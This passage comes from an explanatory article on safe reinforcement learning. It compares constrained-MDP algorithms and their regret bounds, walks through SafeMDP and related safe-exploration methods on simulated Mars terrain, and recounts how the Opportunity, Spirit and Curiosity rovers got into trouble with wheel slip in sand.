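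C-UCRL also needs a baseline and may also have to wait until its linear program has a solution. Designers who know P and one harmless region can check that a baseline is safe by computing a policy for staying in that region and how often it would leave. Without P, they cannot calculate how often any policy will enter a hazard, so they need evidence from earlier runs or a physical reason, such as a fence, to think the baseline is safe without knowing exact probabilities.

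### When nobody can name a safe policy

Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, for cases where the designers believe that a safe policy exists but cannot say which one it is. The designers need to know only the cost c⁰ that some unknown policy achieves. The robot explores from the start because it uses optimistic cost estimates. To bring the cost back towards the limit, the algorithm raises a penalty weight on cost whenever the estimated cost is too high. It also temporarily tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number.

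The robot breaks the limit in early episodes. The theorem bounds the total amount by which its expected costs exceed τ over all episodes. This bound does not grow with K, but it can still be large. In the three-state example, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at least as large as the total from about 12,000 episodes that each exceed τ by the most possible.

The total violation is also a lenient measure, because episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can alternate between exceeding the limit and staying under it and still have a total violation of zero. A careful episode does not make up for one in which the robot tips over. According to Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, a later algorithm by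 Stradi and colleagues keeps the total bounded independently of the number of episodes even when only the excesses are counted. The algorithm still exceeds the limit while it searches for a safe policy.

### The price in reward

With a known baseline, the regret of Liu and colleagues' first algorithm over K episodes is at most of the order of

(H³/Δ)·√(S³·A·K) + H⁵·S³·A / min(Δ², Δ)

up to constants and logarithms. The first term comes from learning and grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The second comes mostly from the time spent on the baseline and does not grow with K. A small margin Δ makes both terms larger, because it leaves the robot little room to try anything new and forces it to inflate its reward estimates more to make exploration worthwhile.

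No policy can earn more than H per episode, so regret over K episodes cannot exceed HK. The first term is smaller than HK only when K exceeds about H⁴S³A/Δ². With 100 states, four actions, 100 steps per episode and a margin of 10, this is about 4 trillion episodes.

Bura and colleagues later removed a factor of √S with two changes. First, they let the linear program choose the most favourable kernel in the confidence set, which encourages exploration. A policy that meets the limit under that kernel may break it under the true one, so they keep a penalty on the cost to cover the difference. Second, they use narrower confidence intervals for next states that are very unlikely or almost certain. In 20 simulated runs, their algorithm stopped using the baseline much sooner than Liu and colleagues' did and never broke the limit.

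Yu and colleagues reduce the margin by a further factor of √H by bounding the variance of the future cost over a whole episode. The variances at the individual steps have an expected sum of at most 2H². The earlier margins assume that a wrong next state can cost as much as H at every step, which would make the sum about H³. With the tighter bound, the main coefficient in the margin falls from 2H to 8√H, which is an improvement for episodes of more than 16 steps.

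They tested this on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes. Their regret was lower than that of Bura and colleagues' algorithm, and neither algorithm exceeded the cost limit. However, the published margin also contains a term of at least 10⁴·H²·S² divided by the number of visits. In this problem, that term would exceed 400 per step even after 200,000 visits, while the total cost of an episode is at most 30. The linear program would then never have a solution, so the simulation presumably used smaller margins than the theorem requires. If so, the lack of violations is encouraging but does not test the theorem.

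The newest algorithm, by Zuo and Stradi, randomly chooses between the baseline and a candidate policy before each episode, rather than waiting for a baseline phase to end. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 3, the baseline's expected cost is at most 1, and the candidate's could be as high as 6 given the data. If the robot picks the baseline with probability 0.6, its expected cost is at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, which equals the limit. But this is an average over both policies, and in the 40 per cent of episodes in which the candidate runs, the expected cost may be twice the limit. Like any limit on an average, this one is unsuitable for hazards that the robot must never enter.

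The coin tosses let the robot look for a better baseline than the one it was built with. Let Δ* be the largest margin of any policy. The algorithm finds a policy with at least half that margin and uses it as the baseline for exploration, so Δ* replaces Δ in the leading term of the regret.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Initial episodes on the baseline, or searching for a better one |
|---|---|---|
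| Liu and colleagues | H³·√(S³AK)/Δ | H⁴S³A/min(Δ², Δ) |
| Bura and colleagues | H³·S·√(AK)/Δ | H⁴S²A/Δ² |
| Yu and colleagues | H^2.5·S·√(AK)/Δ | H³S²A/Δ² |
| Zuo and Stradi | H³·S·√(AK)/Δ* | H⁴S²A/(Δ·Δ*) |

All entries omit constant and logarithmic factors. The last row is for a harder problem, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

For that harder problem, Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe can avoid a regret of order √K/Δ* + 1/(Δ·Δ*). Their proof uses single-step episodes, which have no transitions to learn. A robot with a perfect motion model would therefore incur the same extra regret from starting cautiously, as long as it had to learn the costs.

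Staying safe while learning accounts for many of the episodes required. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes are needed to find a policy within ε of the best. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, which matches the lower bound for learning with no constraint. If the final policy must stay within the limit, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²Δ*²). Both results allow the policies tried during learning to break the limit and assume that rewards and costs are known, so they suit a simulator better than a robot that has to learn on site.

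### Why the rate with unknown P looks better than C-UCRL's

C-UCRL, which is given the transition probabilities P, has regret that grows as T^(3/4) in the number of steps. Liu and colleagues' algorithm has to learn P, and its regret grows as √K in the number of episodes. Knowing P cannot make the learning problem harder, because an algorithm that has P can always ignore it, so the difference between these rates does not show that a robot learns faster without P.

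The two rates apply to different settings. C-UCRL's robot makes one endless run without resets, and the exponent is 3/4 because the algorithm relies on baseline phases to visit every state-action pair. In the episodic setting, the robot returns to its start after H steps, so a mistake cannot affect more than one episode. The episodic proof also does not require guaranteed visits to every pair, because an uncertain pair adds to the regret only if the current policy is likely to visit it, and each visit makes it less uncertain.

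A fairer comparison keeps everything fixed except knowledge of P. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) lists bounds for both cases in episodic problems with no safety limit and with rewards that change arbitrarily. The best listed bound is of order H√K if P is known and H²·S·√(A·K) if it is not. Both grow as √K, so not knowing P changes only the multiplier. For 100 states, four actions and 100 steps per episode, the multiplier is 20,000 times larger. These are upper bounds from different algorithms, so the true gap may be smaller.

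### How many visits one state-action pair needs

Suppose a robot must estimate the mean cost of one state-action pair to within 0.05, with a failure probability of at most 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, n visits to the pair are enough if 2·exp(−2n·0.05²) ≤ 0.001, which gives about 1,520 visits.

Now suppose that the action can lead to five next states, and that the robot wants their probabilities to within 0.05 in L1 distance. The L1 error is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states, so every group must be accurate to within 0.025. Five states form 30 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all five. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group gives a version of Weissman's inequality:

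30·exp(−n·0.05²/2) ≤ 0.001

This requires about 8,250 visits, more than five times as many.

Even that understates the difference, because transition errors compound over an episode. To guarantee that the predicted cost over 100 steps is as accurate as it would be with cost errors of 0.05 alone, the L1 error would have to be about 0.002, which would take about 5 million visits to each state-action pair. This is a worst case, and a robot whose actions nearly always have the same result would need far fewer visits.

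No rover could collect this much data cell by cell. A site ten metres square, divided into one-metre cells with four directions of travel, has 400 state-action pairs. Learning the costs would take 608,000 moves, and learning the transition probabilities would take 3.3 million. At 100 moves a day, that is about 17 years for the costs and 90 years for the transition probabilities, not counting the driving needed to return to each cell. With a failure probability of 0.001 for each pair, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong could still be as high as 0.4. The wheels would also churn up the ground long before the rover finished sampling, and if one of the cells is a cliff edge, a single visit could destroy the robot.

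Knowing P removes the 90 years but leaves the 17 years, so C-UCRL would also be impractical on this site. Whether or not P is known, the robot has to use measurements from one place to predict what it will find in another. A Gaussian process can do this for costs if safety varies smoothly.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes each state-action pair by d known features and assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of them. A robot that learns this function in one place can apply it everywhere. Given a known safe policy, the paper's algorithm meets the safety limit in every episode with high probability. Its regret over K episodes is of order √(d⁵·H⁸·K)/Δ, which doesn't depend on the number of states. For simplicity, the paper takes the reward and the safety measure as known. The bounds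 still grow steeply with the episode length H. With ten features, 100 steps per episode and a safety margin Δ of 10, the bound on the number of episodes that run the known safe policy is about a billion, though it would be no higher on a larger map.

The designers still have to know which features determine P, even though they no longer have to know P itself. If a rover's features include slope but not the depth of loose sand, two cells can have the same features but different transition probabilities. The confidence set may then exclude the true P however much data the robot collects, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

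On uniform ground, the robot can pool data from different cells, which can make motion easier to learn than risk. If "drive forward one metre" has the same five possible results in all 100 cells, the robot would need about 8,250 moves in each direction, or 33,000 in total, instead of the 3.3 million. Engineers could make most of those moves in a test yard before launch if the ground there closely resembled the ground at the site. The rover would still have to learn on site where the hazards are.

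## A simulated rover exploring a height map of Mars

A rover would need decades to learn a small site if it had to visit every cell thousands of times. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm that needs far fewer measurements because it makes two strong assumptions: safety varies smoothly enough for a Gaussian process to predict it, and every action leads to exactly one next state, which the designers know in advance. In Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's test, a simulated rover used 525 measurements to explore most of the safely reachable ground on an 8,400-cell map of Mars.

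The rover's task is to find out how much of the map it can visit without ever taking an unsafe step, and it has no reward to maximise.

### Safe, reachable and returnable states

The known transition function f(s,a) gives the state reached by taking action a in state s. The unknown safety function g(s) must stay at or above a threshold h at every step. For each state, the Gaussian process gives an interval for g(s), from a pessimistic estimate l(s) to an optimistic estimate u(s). SafeMDP keeps the overlap of all the intervals so far, so a state classified as safe stays classified as safe.

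The user supplies a few starting states that are known to be safe and have safe paths between them. SafeMDP then enlarges this set, called Ŝ. A new state s must pass three tests to join it:

1. It is safe, meaning that l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h for some state s′ already in Ŝ. Here d is the distance between the two states and L limits how quickly safety can change with distance.
2. It is reachable, meaning that one action from a state in Ŝ leads to it.
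3. It is returnable, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from it back to Ŝ through states that all pass the first test.

SafeMDP checks returnability by working backwards. If S is the set of states that pass the first test, the states that can return in one step are

R₁ = Ŝ ∪ {s in S : f(s,a) is in Ŝ for some action a}

Replacing Ŝ with R₁ on the right-hand side gives the states from which the rover can return in two steps. SafeMDP repeats this until it finds no new states.

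On a slope, safety also depends on the direction of travel, so for the Mars task SafeMDP assigns safety to moves between cells instead of to cells. Suppose a rover can climb at most 0.47 m between neighbouring cells, and cells A, B, D and C form a square, in that order. The rover is in A, at a height of 0.2 m. B is at 0.5 m, D is at −0.3 m, and the height of C is unknown. The rover could climb to B and drive down to D, but it could not climb the 0.8 m back to B, so D is off limits. If a measurement then shows that C is at 0.1 m, D is no longer off limits, because the rover can return from it by climbing 0.4 m to C and another 0.1 m to A.

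SafeMDP chooses its next destination from the "expanders", the states in Ŝ where a favourable measurement would show that some new state is safe. It picks the most uncertain expander, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path and updates the Gaussian process with the rover's measurement. It stops once it has estimated the safety of every expander to a chosen accuracy.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never takes an unsafe step and eventually finds all the states it could safely reach, up to the chosen accuracy. The theorem applies only to a robot that moves according to f, because f determines which states the robot can reach, which it can return from and which paths are safe to drive.

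### The experiment on Martian terrain

The terrain data came from HiRISE, a camera in orbit around Mars. The test area was 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The simulation modelled the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which can travel about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth, so a future rover would benefit from judging the ground for itself.

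The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. If it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30°, it failed and might be damaged. Otherwise it always arrived in the cell it had chosen. The safety function for a move from s to s′ was the height difference H(s) − H(s′), and the threshold was −tan(25°) times the cell width, so SafeMDP did not plan climbs steeper than 25°. SafeMDP modelled the heights with a Gaussian process, which also gave it a model of the height differences.

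Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | What it left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nothing | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| No expanders | The preference for measurements that could enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small area |
| No returnability | The check for a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
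| No safety threshold | The slope limit | Drove into the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random | Every check | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The method with no safety threshold still checked that the rover had a way back. It drove the rover into the crater because the transition function f doesn't include heights, so under f the rover could drive out again. Checking for a way back is therefore useful only if the algorithm also knows which moves are too steep.

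The comparison covers a single patch of terrain, and its designers had to tune the Gaussian process so that exploration was both safe and reasonably quick. They could do this because they had the whole map. A rover at a new site would have to rely on settings chosen for other terrain.

### How much caution the rover had

Across a one-metre cell, a 30° slope rises 0.577 m and a 25° slope rises 0.466 m, so planning for 25° leaves a margin of 0.11 m. The noise in each height measurement is assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.075 m, so the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.106 m, nearly as large as the margin. If the rover relied on just two measurements, a slope it measured as 25° would have about a 15 per cent chance of being steeper than 30°.

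SafeMDP does better by combining nearby measurements and using the pessimistic end of the interval μ ± √β·σ. The experiment fixed β at 2, which puts the pessimistic estimate 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. A move that only just passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being steeper than 25°. For it to be steeper than 30°, the predicted height difference must be wrong by a further 0.11 m. If the Gaussian process predicts that difference with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the chance of a slope steeper than 30° is about 1 in 7,000. Much of the protection therefore comes from planning with a limit of 25° instead of 30°.

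The theorem requires a far larger value:

β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ)

B limits how rough the safety function can be, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide. For δ = 0.05, even a γ_t of 1 makes β more than 8,000 at the first measurement. The interval then extends about 90 standard deviations to each side. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, that is 4.5 m, nearly ten times the permitted climb. The rover could not leave its starting cells until it had measured them many more times. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause chose the smaller value to make each iteration safe, not the whole run. The simulation's safe result is therefore evidence that SafeMDP works with practical settings, which the theorem does not cover.

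### Treating Mars as flat

The simulated terrain has many slopes, but in the transition model f, every move succeeds regardless of slope. All the uncertainty about the terrain is in the safety function.

This works because f does not have to be right everywhere. Let f*(s,a) be the state in which the rover really ends up. SafeMDP executes only moves that it believes are safe, so its guarantee needs

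f*(s,a) = f(s,a) whenever g(s,a) ≥ h

On a slope that is too steep, f predicts that the rover will arrive, but it may stall or tip over. This error does no harm because the safety function rules out the move before the rover tries it. The designers therefore need to know the dynamics only for safe moves, not for the whole planet.

The approach is sound if the danger begins at a threshold that the rover can assess beforehand, and if the rover moves reliably on the safe side of it. A firm rock slope is a reasonable example because the rover can estimate the gradient from nearby heights, stay off the steep part and drive predictably on the rest.

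It fails if the danger is that the rover ends up in a different cell from the one f predicts. Suppose a rover drives along the rim of a crater on a gentle gradient, and loose ground carries it one cell sideways, over the edge. The height map was accurate and the planned move was well within the slope limit, so the safety function allowed it, but f was wrong about where the move would take the rover. More height measurements would not help, just as more cost data would not help C-UCRL.

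The safety function in the Mars experiment also misses some hazards that depend on height. It compares only the heights of the start and the destination, so it allows a move along the side of a 40° hill, where the height difference is zero. It also allows a drop of any size. The returnability test usually prevents such drops, since the rover could not climb back up. But if a two-metre ledge has a gentle ramp around the back, SafeMDP would let the rover drive off the ledge. A better safety function could account for sideways tilt and limit descents without changing f.

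Slip on ordinary slopes is harder to deal with. Moldovan and Abbeel cite the same engineering guide for the Mars Science Laboratory as the SafeMDP experiment, but for a different limit. They write that the rover can climb only up to 5° without slipping. A 5° slope rises 0.087 m across a one-metre cell, and SafeMDP permits climbs of up to five times that height, so the rover may slip on some of them. Whether f is accurate on those climbs depends on how much the rover slips and whether it can correct its course.

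The designers could lower the threshold to 5°, which would rule out the slopes where slip is expected, but the permitted climb of 0.087 m would then be smaller than the 0.106 m standard deviation of the difference between two measurements. The rover would need many more measurements to confirm that each move is safe, and much of the map would become off limits.

### Why moves between cells can be predictable when wheels are not

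It is more reasonable to assume known dynamics for moves between cells than for individual wheel commands. To carry out an action such as "go to the next cell", the rover can drive a short distance, measure its position, correct its heading and continue until it arrives. The outcome of the whole move can therefore be nearly deterministic even if the result of each wheel command is uncertain.

The size of the cells affects how often a rover ends up outside the cell it aims for. Suppose it aims for the centre of a one-metre cell and the error in its final position is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m in each direction. It then ends up outside the cell about 0.2 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.25 m, this rises to about 9 per cent. In a ten-metre cell, either error would be negligible.

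Larger cells make the rover's motion more predictable but hazards harder to detect. A 25° slope limit allows a rise of 4.7 m between the centres of two adjacent ten-metre cells, and that rise could be a steady slope or a cliff with flat ground on both sides. The designers therefore need cells that are large compared with the rover's position error but small compared with the hazards.

Feedback also has to come from something other than the wheels, because a rover that estimates its position by counting wheel turns can't detect wheel slip. Cameras or other sensors can reveal the error, but the rover still needs enough grip to correct it, and steering won't help if the ground is so loose that the wheels spin in place. Designers therefore have to predict where the controller will fail and include those places in the safety function.

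The SafeMDP experiment does not test this defence, because its simulator always moves the rover to the intended cell and does not model wheels, position errors or a controller. The defence is plausible for a slow rover with good sensors on firm ground, and engineers could check it by measuring how often the rover ends a move in the wrong cell.

### Returning when a move can go wrong

Returnability is sensitive to small motion errors because a return path can contain many moves. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of ending in the wrong cell, a 50-move return goes exactly as planned with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

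A rover that ends up in the wrong cell can measure its position again and plan a new route. In the middle of a large safe area, the error adds only a few moves. Replanning fails if the new cell is dangerous or has no way out. If 1 per cent of moves end in the wrong cell and one in ten of those cells is a trap, the chance of being trapped is 0.1 per cent per move, or about 5 per cent over a 50-move return.

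Exploration involves many such trips. If the rover drove an average of 20 moves between measurements, it would make 10,500 moves to take 525 measurements. To keep the total chance of being trapped below 5 per cent, the average chance per move would have to be below about 1 in 200,000. SafeMDP may also make errors more dangerous, because the measurements that could enlarge the safe set tend to lie near its edge.

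Random motion also makes it harder to classify individual cells as safe. With deterministic moves, a cell either has a safe way back or does not, however often the rover visits it. But if each drive along a crater's rim has a small chance of sending the rover over the edge, a thousand drives may be too risky even if one is acceptable. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action. They conclude that safety has to be a property of the policy, because it can depend on how often the robot visits a state. For random motion, SafeMDP's yes-or-no test would therefore have to become a limit on the probability of failing to return.

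Determinism helps even if the robot does not know f at the start. The algorithm by Bıyık and colleagues stores each observed transition as a triplet of state, action and next state, and treats a longer path as known if it consists entirely of stored triplets. One observation of each move is enough because the same action from the same state always has the same result, whereas the earlier example with random transitions needed about 8,250. Much of this reduction comes from the absence of randomness, since knowing f in advance removes the need for only the first observation of each move.

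### A Mars task with uncertain dynamics

Moldovan and Abbeel had already simulated a rover in the same region of Mars, but they treated the unknown heights as uncertainty about the dynamics. Their map covered two kilometres by one, with cells 20 metres wide. A move succeeded if the slope was between 45° downhill and 5° uphill. Otherwise the rover stayed where it was. Because the heights were uncertain, the outcomes of moves were too.

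Both experiments therefore deal with the same unknown, the heights of the terrain. SafeMDP predicts that a steep climb will succeed but forbids it as unsafe, while Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm assigns a probability to its success. In both experiments, the heights fully determine whether a move succeeds. The rover never slips at random, so neither experiment provides evidence about slip.

The simulated rover explored for 15,000 steps while required to keep a chosen probability of being able to return home. Its progress was measured by the fall in entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the heights.

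| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 7,680 |
| 90 per cent | 12,660 |
| 70 per cent | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover learned more when it was allowed to take more risk, but it did worst with no safety requirement, because it soon got stuck in a crater. With a 100 per cent requirement, it could not explore. When Moldovan and Abbeel imposed the 98 per cent requirement using only the average transition model, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

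Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm is cautious because it uses a lower bound on the probability of return. If a move has probability p of being possible, the bound includes a penalty of 2p(1−p) each time the rover attempts it. If the only return path has 50 moves, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being possible, the whole path is open with probability 0.61. But each move lowers the bound by about 0.02, so after 50 moves the bound is close to zero and the algorithm would reject the path. They found that a penalty half as large would have been enough in practice.

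SafeMDP avoids this calculation. Because its moves are deterministic, it can work out which moves are safe separately from where they lead, then find return routes with an ordinary shortest-path search. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has to solve two planning problems after every step, which took about six seconds at the 98 per cent level, but it accepts any probability distribution over transition models. Designers could give it models in which the rover drifts sideways at random, which SafeMDP cannot represent.

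### Later algorithms with known moves

Several later algorithms keep SafeMDP's assumption that moves are deterministic and improve other parts of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, which explores only as much as it needs to reach a goal. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that are almost certainly safe and an optimistic set of states that might be safe. It plans a promising route through the optimistic set, then takes measurements from the pessimistic set to check whether that route is safe.

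On maps from 16 locations on Mars, with ten-metre steps, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30 per cent of the measurements that SafeMDP needed. Both algorithms are given the correct result of each move, so the improvement comes from better use of terrain data. GoOSE's safety function uses the absolute slope, which is meant to rule out steep descents as well as steep climbs. (The published inequality lacks a minus sign and, as written, would allow any slope.) The researchers took 1,000 measurements at random points on each map to tune the Gaussian process, and suggest that satellite images could supply these for a real site.

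The algorithm by Wachi and Sui adds an unknown reward, so its problem has nearly the same knowns and unknowns as C-UCRL's, but with a limit at every step. The rover first explores what is safe and then seeks reward within the safe area. To save time, it ends the first phase once its plan stays inside the safe area even when rewards outside are overestimated. On a Martian map of 40 by 30 cells, the best version earned 81 per cent of the reward available to a rover that knew everything from the start. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, earned 34 per cent. Neither took an unsafe action.

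That version temporarily treats uncertainty about safety as uncertainty about the dynamics. If a cell has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the planner assumes that a move there succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a worthless state with no exit. The rover uses these artificial probabilities only to decide when to stop exploring. Its actual moves are still deterministic, and it makes only those that pass the pessimistic safety test.

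Safety can also change with time. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) simulated a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where a cell was unsafe if it was too dark. The way back to a place that was safe earlier may lead into shadow, so the algorithm requires the rover to be able to reach a place that will be safe at the next time step. With this algorithm, the rover took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 for a version that ignored the passage of time. The paper excludes cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear suddenly.

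Motion and safety are easier to model separately when the hazard is darkness rather than a slope, because a shadow does not change how the wheels grip the ground. But safety still depends on the rover's speed. In the lunar simulation, every move takes exactly one time step of about 1.8 hours. Soft ground could delay a real rover, which might then arrive after the light had gone even if it followed the planned route exactly.

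## Real Mars rovers in sand, where slip is both motion and hazard

Simulated rovers on maps of Mars reached every cell they aimed for, provided the slope was not too steep, but real rovers often stop short of their target on sand. Opportunity spent more than five weeks stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, Spirit drove into soft ground in 2009 and never got out, and Curiosity turned back from a sandy valley in 2014.

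All three had trouble with slip, the fraction of commanded wheel travel that does not become motion over the ground:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance commanded)

According to the space news site Mars Daily, Opportunity's operators commanded a 25 cm arc in June 2005 and the rover moved 17.1 cm. The slip was therefore 1 − 17.1/25, or about 32 per cent. At 100 per cent slip, the wheels spin but the rover does not move. Slip is negative when a rover skids downhill farther than its wheels have turned.

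### Why wheels slip and sink

Engineers often predict the forces on a wheel in soft ground with the Bekker–Wong model, a set of equations with constants fitted to soil tests. Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension*, use it to simulate a rover built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). One equation relates the pressure p under the wheel to the depth z:

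p = (k_c/b + k_φ)·zⁿ

Here b is the wheel's width, and k_c, k_φ and n describe the soil. The wheel sinks until the soil supports the wheel's share of the rover's weight, and the depth it reaches is called the sinkage. A deeply sunk wheel needs more grip because it has to compress more sand in front of it to move forward.

A second equation gives the grip, τ, per unit of contact area:

τ = (c + p·tan φ)·(1 − e^(−j/K))

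The first bracket is the most grip the soil can provide, which depends on its cohesion c (how well the grains stick together) and its friction angle φ. The second bracket is the fraction of that grip in use. It grows with the distance j that the wheel has dragged the soil, and the constant K sets how quickly. A wheel that drags no soil gets no grip, so even a rover that is working properly must slip a little to move on sand.

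Grip increases with slip, but by less and less. An example is a wheel 34 cm across that has sunk 2 cm into a Martian sand simulant, modelled with the constants that Bouton and colleagues use. At the wheel's lowest point, the soil provides about 12 per cent of its maximum grip at zero slip, 53 per cent at 20 per cent slip and 87 per cent at 60 per cent slip. At 100 per cent slip it provides 96 per cent, but the rover no longer moves.

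*Learning to Predict Slip for Ground Robots* (Angelova, Matthies and colleagues, 2006) cites tests in which engineers drove a Mars rover across a tilting table and found that slip was a highly nonlinear function of slope. A small increase in slope can therefore cause a large increase in slip. Spinning wheels also dig into the sand, and a deeper wheel meets more resistance, slips more and digs further.

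### Opportunity and the dune that looked like the others

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity set out to drive 90 metres backwards across a plain of sand ripples. After nearly 40 metres its wheels began to slip, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005), a NASA report. The wheels kept turning, enough to cover the remaining 50 metres or so, but the rover barely moved. It stopped only when it sensed that a turn at the end of the drive had gone wrong.

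Opportunity had driven over dozens of similar-looking dunes without incident, as Science News reported in *Opportunity rolls out of Purgatory*, so its operators had reason to expect an easy crossing. But a few dozen successes cannot rule out a rare failure. Even if all dunes carried the same risk, 36 safe crossings would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of getting stuck as high as 8 per cent per dune. This dune was only about 30 cm tall and 2.5 metres wide, but the wheels sank more than 10 cm into it, according to JPL.

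Engineers spent over a week testing ways to free the rover under simulated Martian conditions. The escape was slow. In eight drives in May, the wheels turned far enough to cover 46 metres, but the rover advanced only 26 cm, JPL reported. That is a slip of 99.4 per cent.

After the escape, the team drove in short arcs with a limit on slip. The 25 cm arc in June 2005 was the first of two on the way back to examine the dune, with a slip limit of 30 per cent. The rover measured 32 per cent, so it did not drive the second arc. That October, the team included slip checks in the drive that backed Opportunity onto firm rock, and *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports a slip of only 3 to 12 per cent over 5.3 metres. Despite these precautions, the rover became embedded again the following June, though less seriously than the first time. *Mars rover opportunity hits rough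 sand* (2006) reports that it made very little progress after almost 24 metres of wheel spin.

### Spirit and the sand under the crust

Spirit got stuck in 2009 when its wheels broke through a crust and churned into the soft sand underneath, according to NASA. The crust had hidden a sand-filled crater about eight metres wide, and the rover was straddling the crater's edge. Cameras can measure the slope of such a surface but not how much weight it will bear.

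Spirit's right front wheel had also stopped turning since launch, and NASA notes that the rover was driving backwards and dragging it. A motion model measured with six working wheels would have been wrong even on familiar ground.

The team prepared the escape on Earth with a test rover. JPL reported that in one five-day rehearsal, the operators judged each drive only from the images and other data the test rover sent back, as they would have to on Mars. The rehearsal tested the operators' decisions, but nobody could check whether the soil in the test bed matched the soil under Spirit. About ten months after the wheels broke through, NASA announced that Spirit would probably never leave the site and that the agency planned to use it as a stationary laboratory.

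### Curiosity and the valley that was meant to spare its wheels

The Mars Science Laboratory team deliberately drove the Curiosity rover into sand. Sharp rocks on the plateaus had punctured and torn its wheels, so the team sent it through valleys where sand would cushion the wheels, according to *Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover Megaripple Crossings up to Sol 710* (2016). (A sol is a Martian day.) In JPL's video *Curiosity Rover Report (Aug. 5, 2014)*, a rover planner said the team had "carefully selected a path" through a series of sand-filled canyons. A drive in one of those canyons had already failed by the time the video appeared, according to the mission log.

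Curiosity had an earlier warning on sol 672, while reversing over a series of ripples. High motor currents prompted the rover to measure its actual motion, and it found 77 per cent slip, over the limit of 60 per cent. *Mars Rover Curiosity Traverses of Sand Ripples* (Stein, Arvidson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the right front wheel sank more than 20 cm. The later journal article on Curiosity's ripple crossings gives a lower maximum, about 30 per cent of the 50 cm wheel diameter, or 15 cm.

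The failed drive came on sol 709 in Hidden Valley, a sandy valley about as long as a football field. The operators commanded a drive of 4.5 metres and required at least 2 metres of progress, but the rover fell short. In *Curiosity update, sols 697-726* (Lakdawalla, 2014), Ashwin Vasavada, the mission's deputy project scientist, says that slip peaked at nearly 80 per cent. The team had thought "some tens of percent" possible. According to JPL, it based that expectation on driving a test rover over sand dunes in California.

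| Drive | Commanded | Achieved | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, 26 April 2005, after the wheels began to slip | About 50 m | Barely any | Close to 100 per cent |
| Opportunity, eight escape drives, May 2005 | 46 m | 0.26 m | 99.4 per cent |
| Opportunity, one arc, June 2005 | 0.25 m | 0.171 m | 32 per cent |
| Curiosity, sol 709, August 2014 | 4.5 m | Under 2 m | Over 55 per cent, with a peak near 80 |

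Curiosity's experience on Mars was a poor guide too. Earlier that year it had crossed a sand ridge up to 1.34 metres high at Dingo Gap. *Alien Aeolian Bedforms* points out that the Hidden Valley ripples were only about a sixth of that height, yet more hazardous. Stein and colleagues point to the spacing of the ripples. When the crests are about a rover's length apart, the leading wheels can carry very little weight while the trailing wheels sink deeply. The effect depends on the angle at which the rover meets the ripples as well as on the sand.

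Accounts differ on how close Curiosity came to getting stuck. Lakdawalla writes that it was never in danger, because its software stopped the drive when slip exceeded the safe level. Arvidson, Maimone and colleagues describe the drives on sols 672 and 709 as "too close to embedding" to plan more like them, in *Curiosity Rover Mobility Issues Crossing Martian Megaripple Fields*. Both accounts mention the automatic stop, but Arvidson and colleagues' judgement carries more weight because three of the four worked at JPL, which runs the mission.

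The team backed out and chose a route north of the valley, accepting some sharp rocks. Project manager Jim Erickson said the valley did not seem navigable "with the desired degree of confidence", Universe Today reported in *Curiosity Skips Drilling, Resumes Mount Sharp Trek after Pounding Slippery Rock*. On sol 1181 the team ran a controlled test on about 8 metres of shallower sand. Slip exceeded 70 per cent in places even though the wheels sank only a few centimetres. From then on, planners avoided ripple fields where all the wheels would be on sand at once.

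### In sand, the cost follows from the transition probabilities

In a safe-learning problem, slip affects the transition probabilities P because it determines where the rover ends up. It is also a natural cost because it is the main sign that the rover may get stuck.

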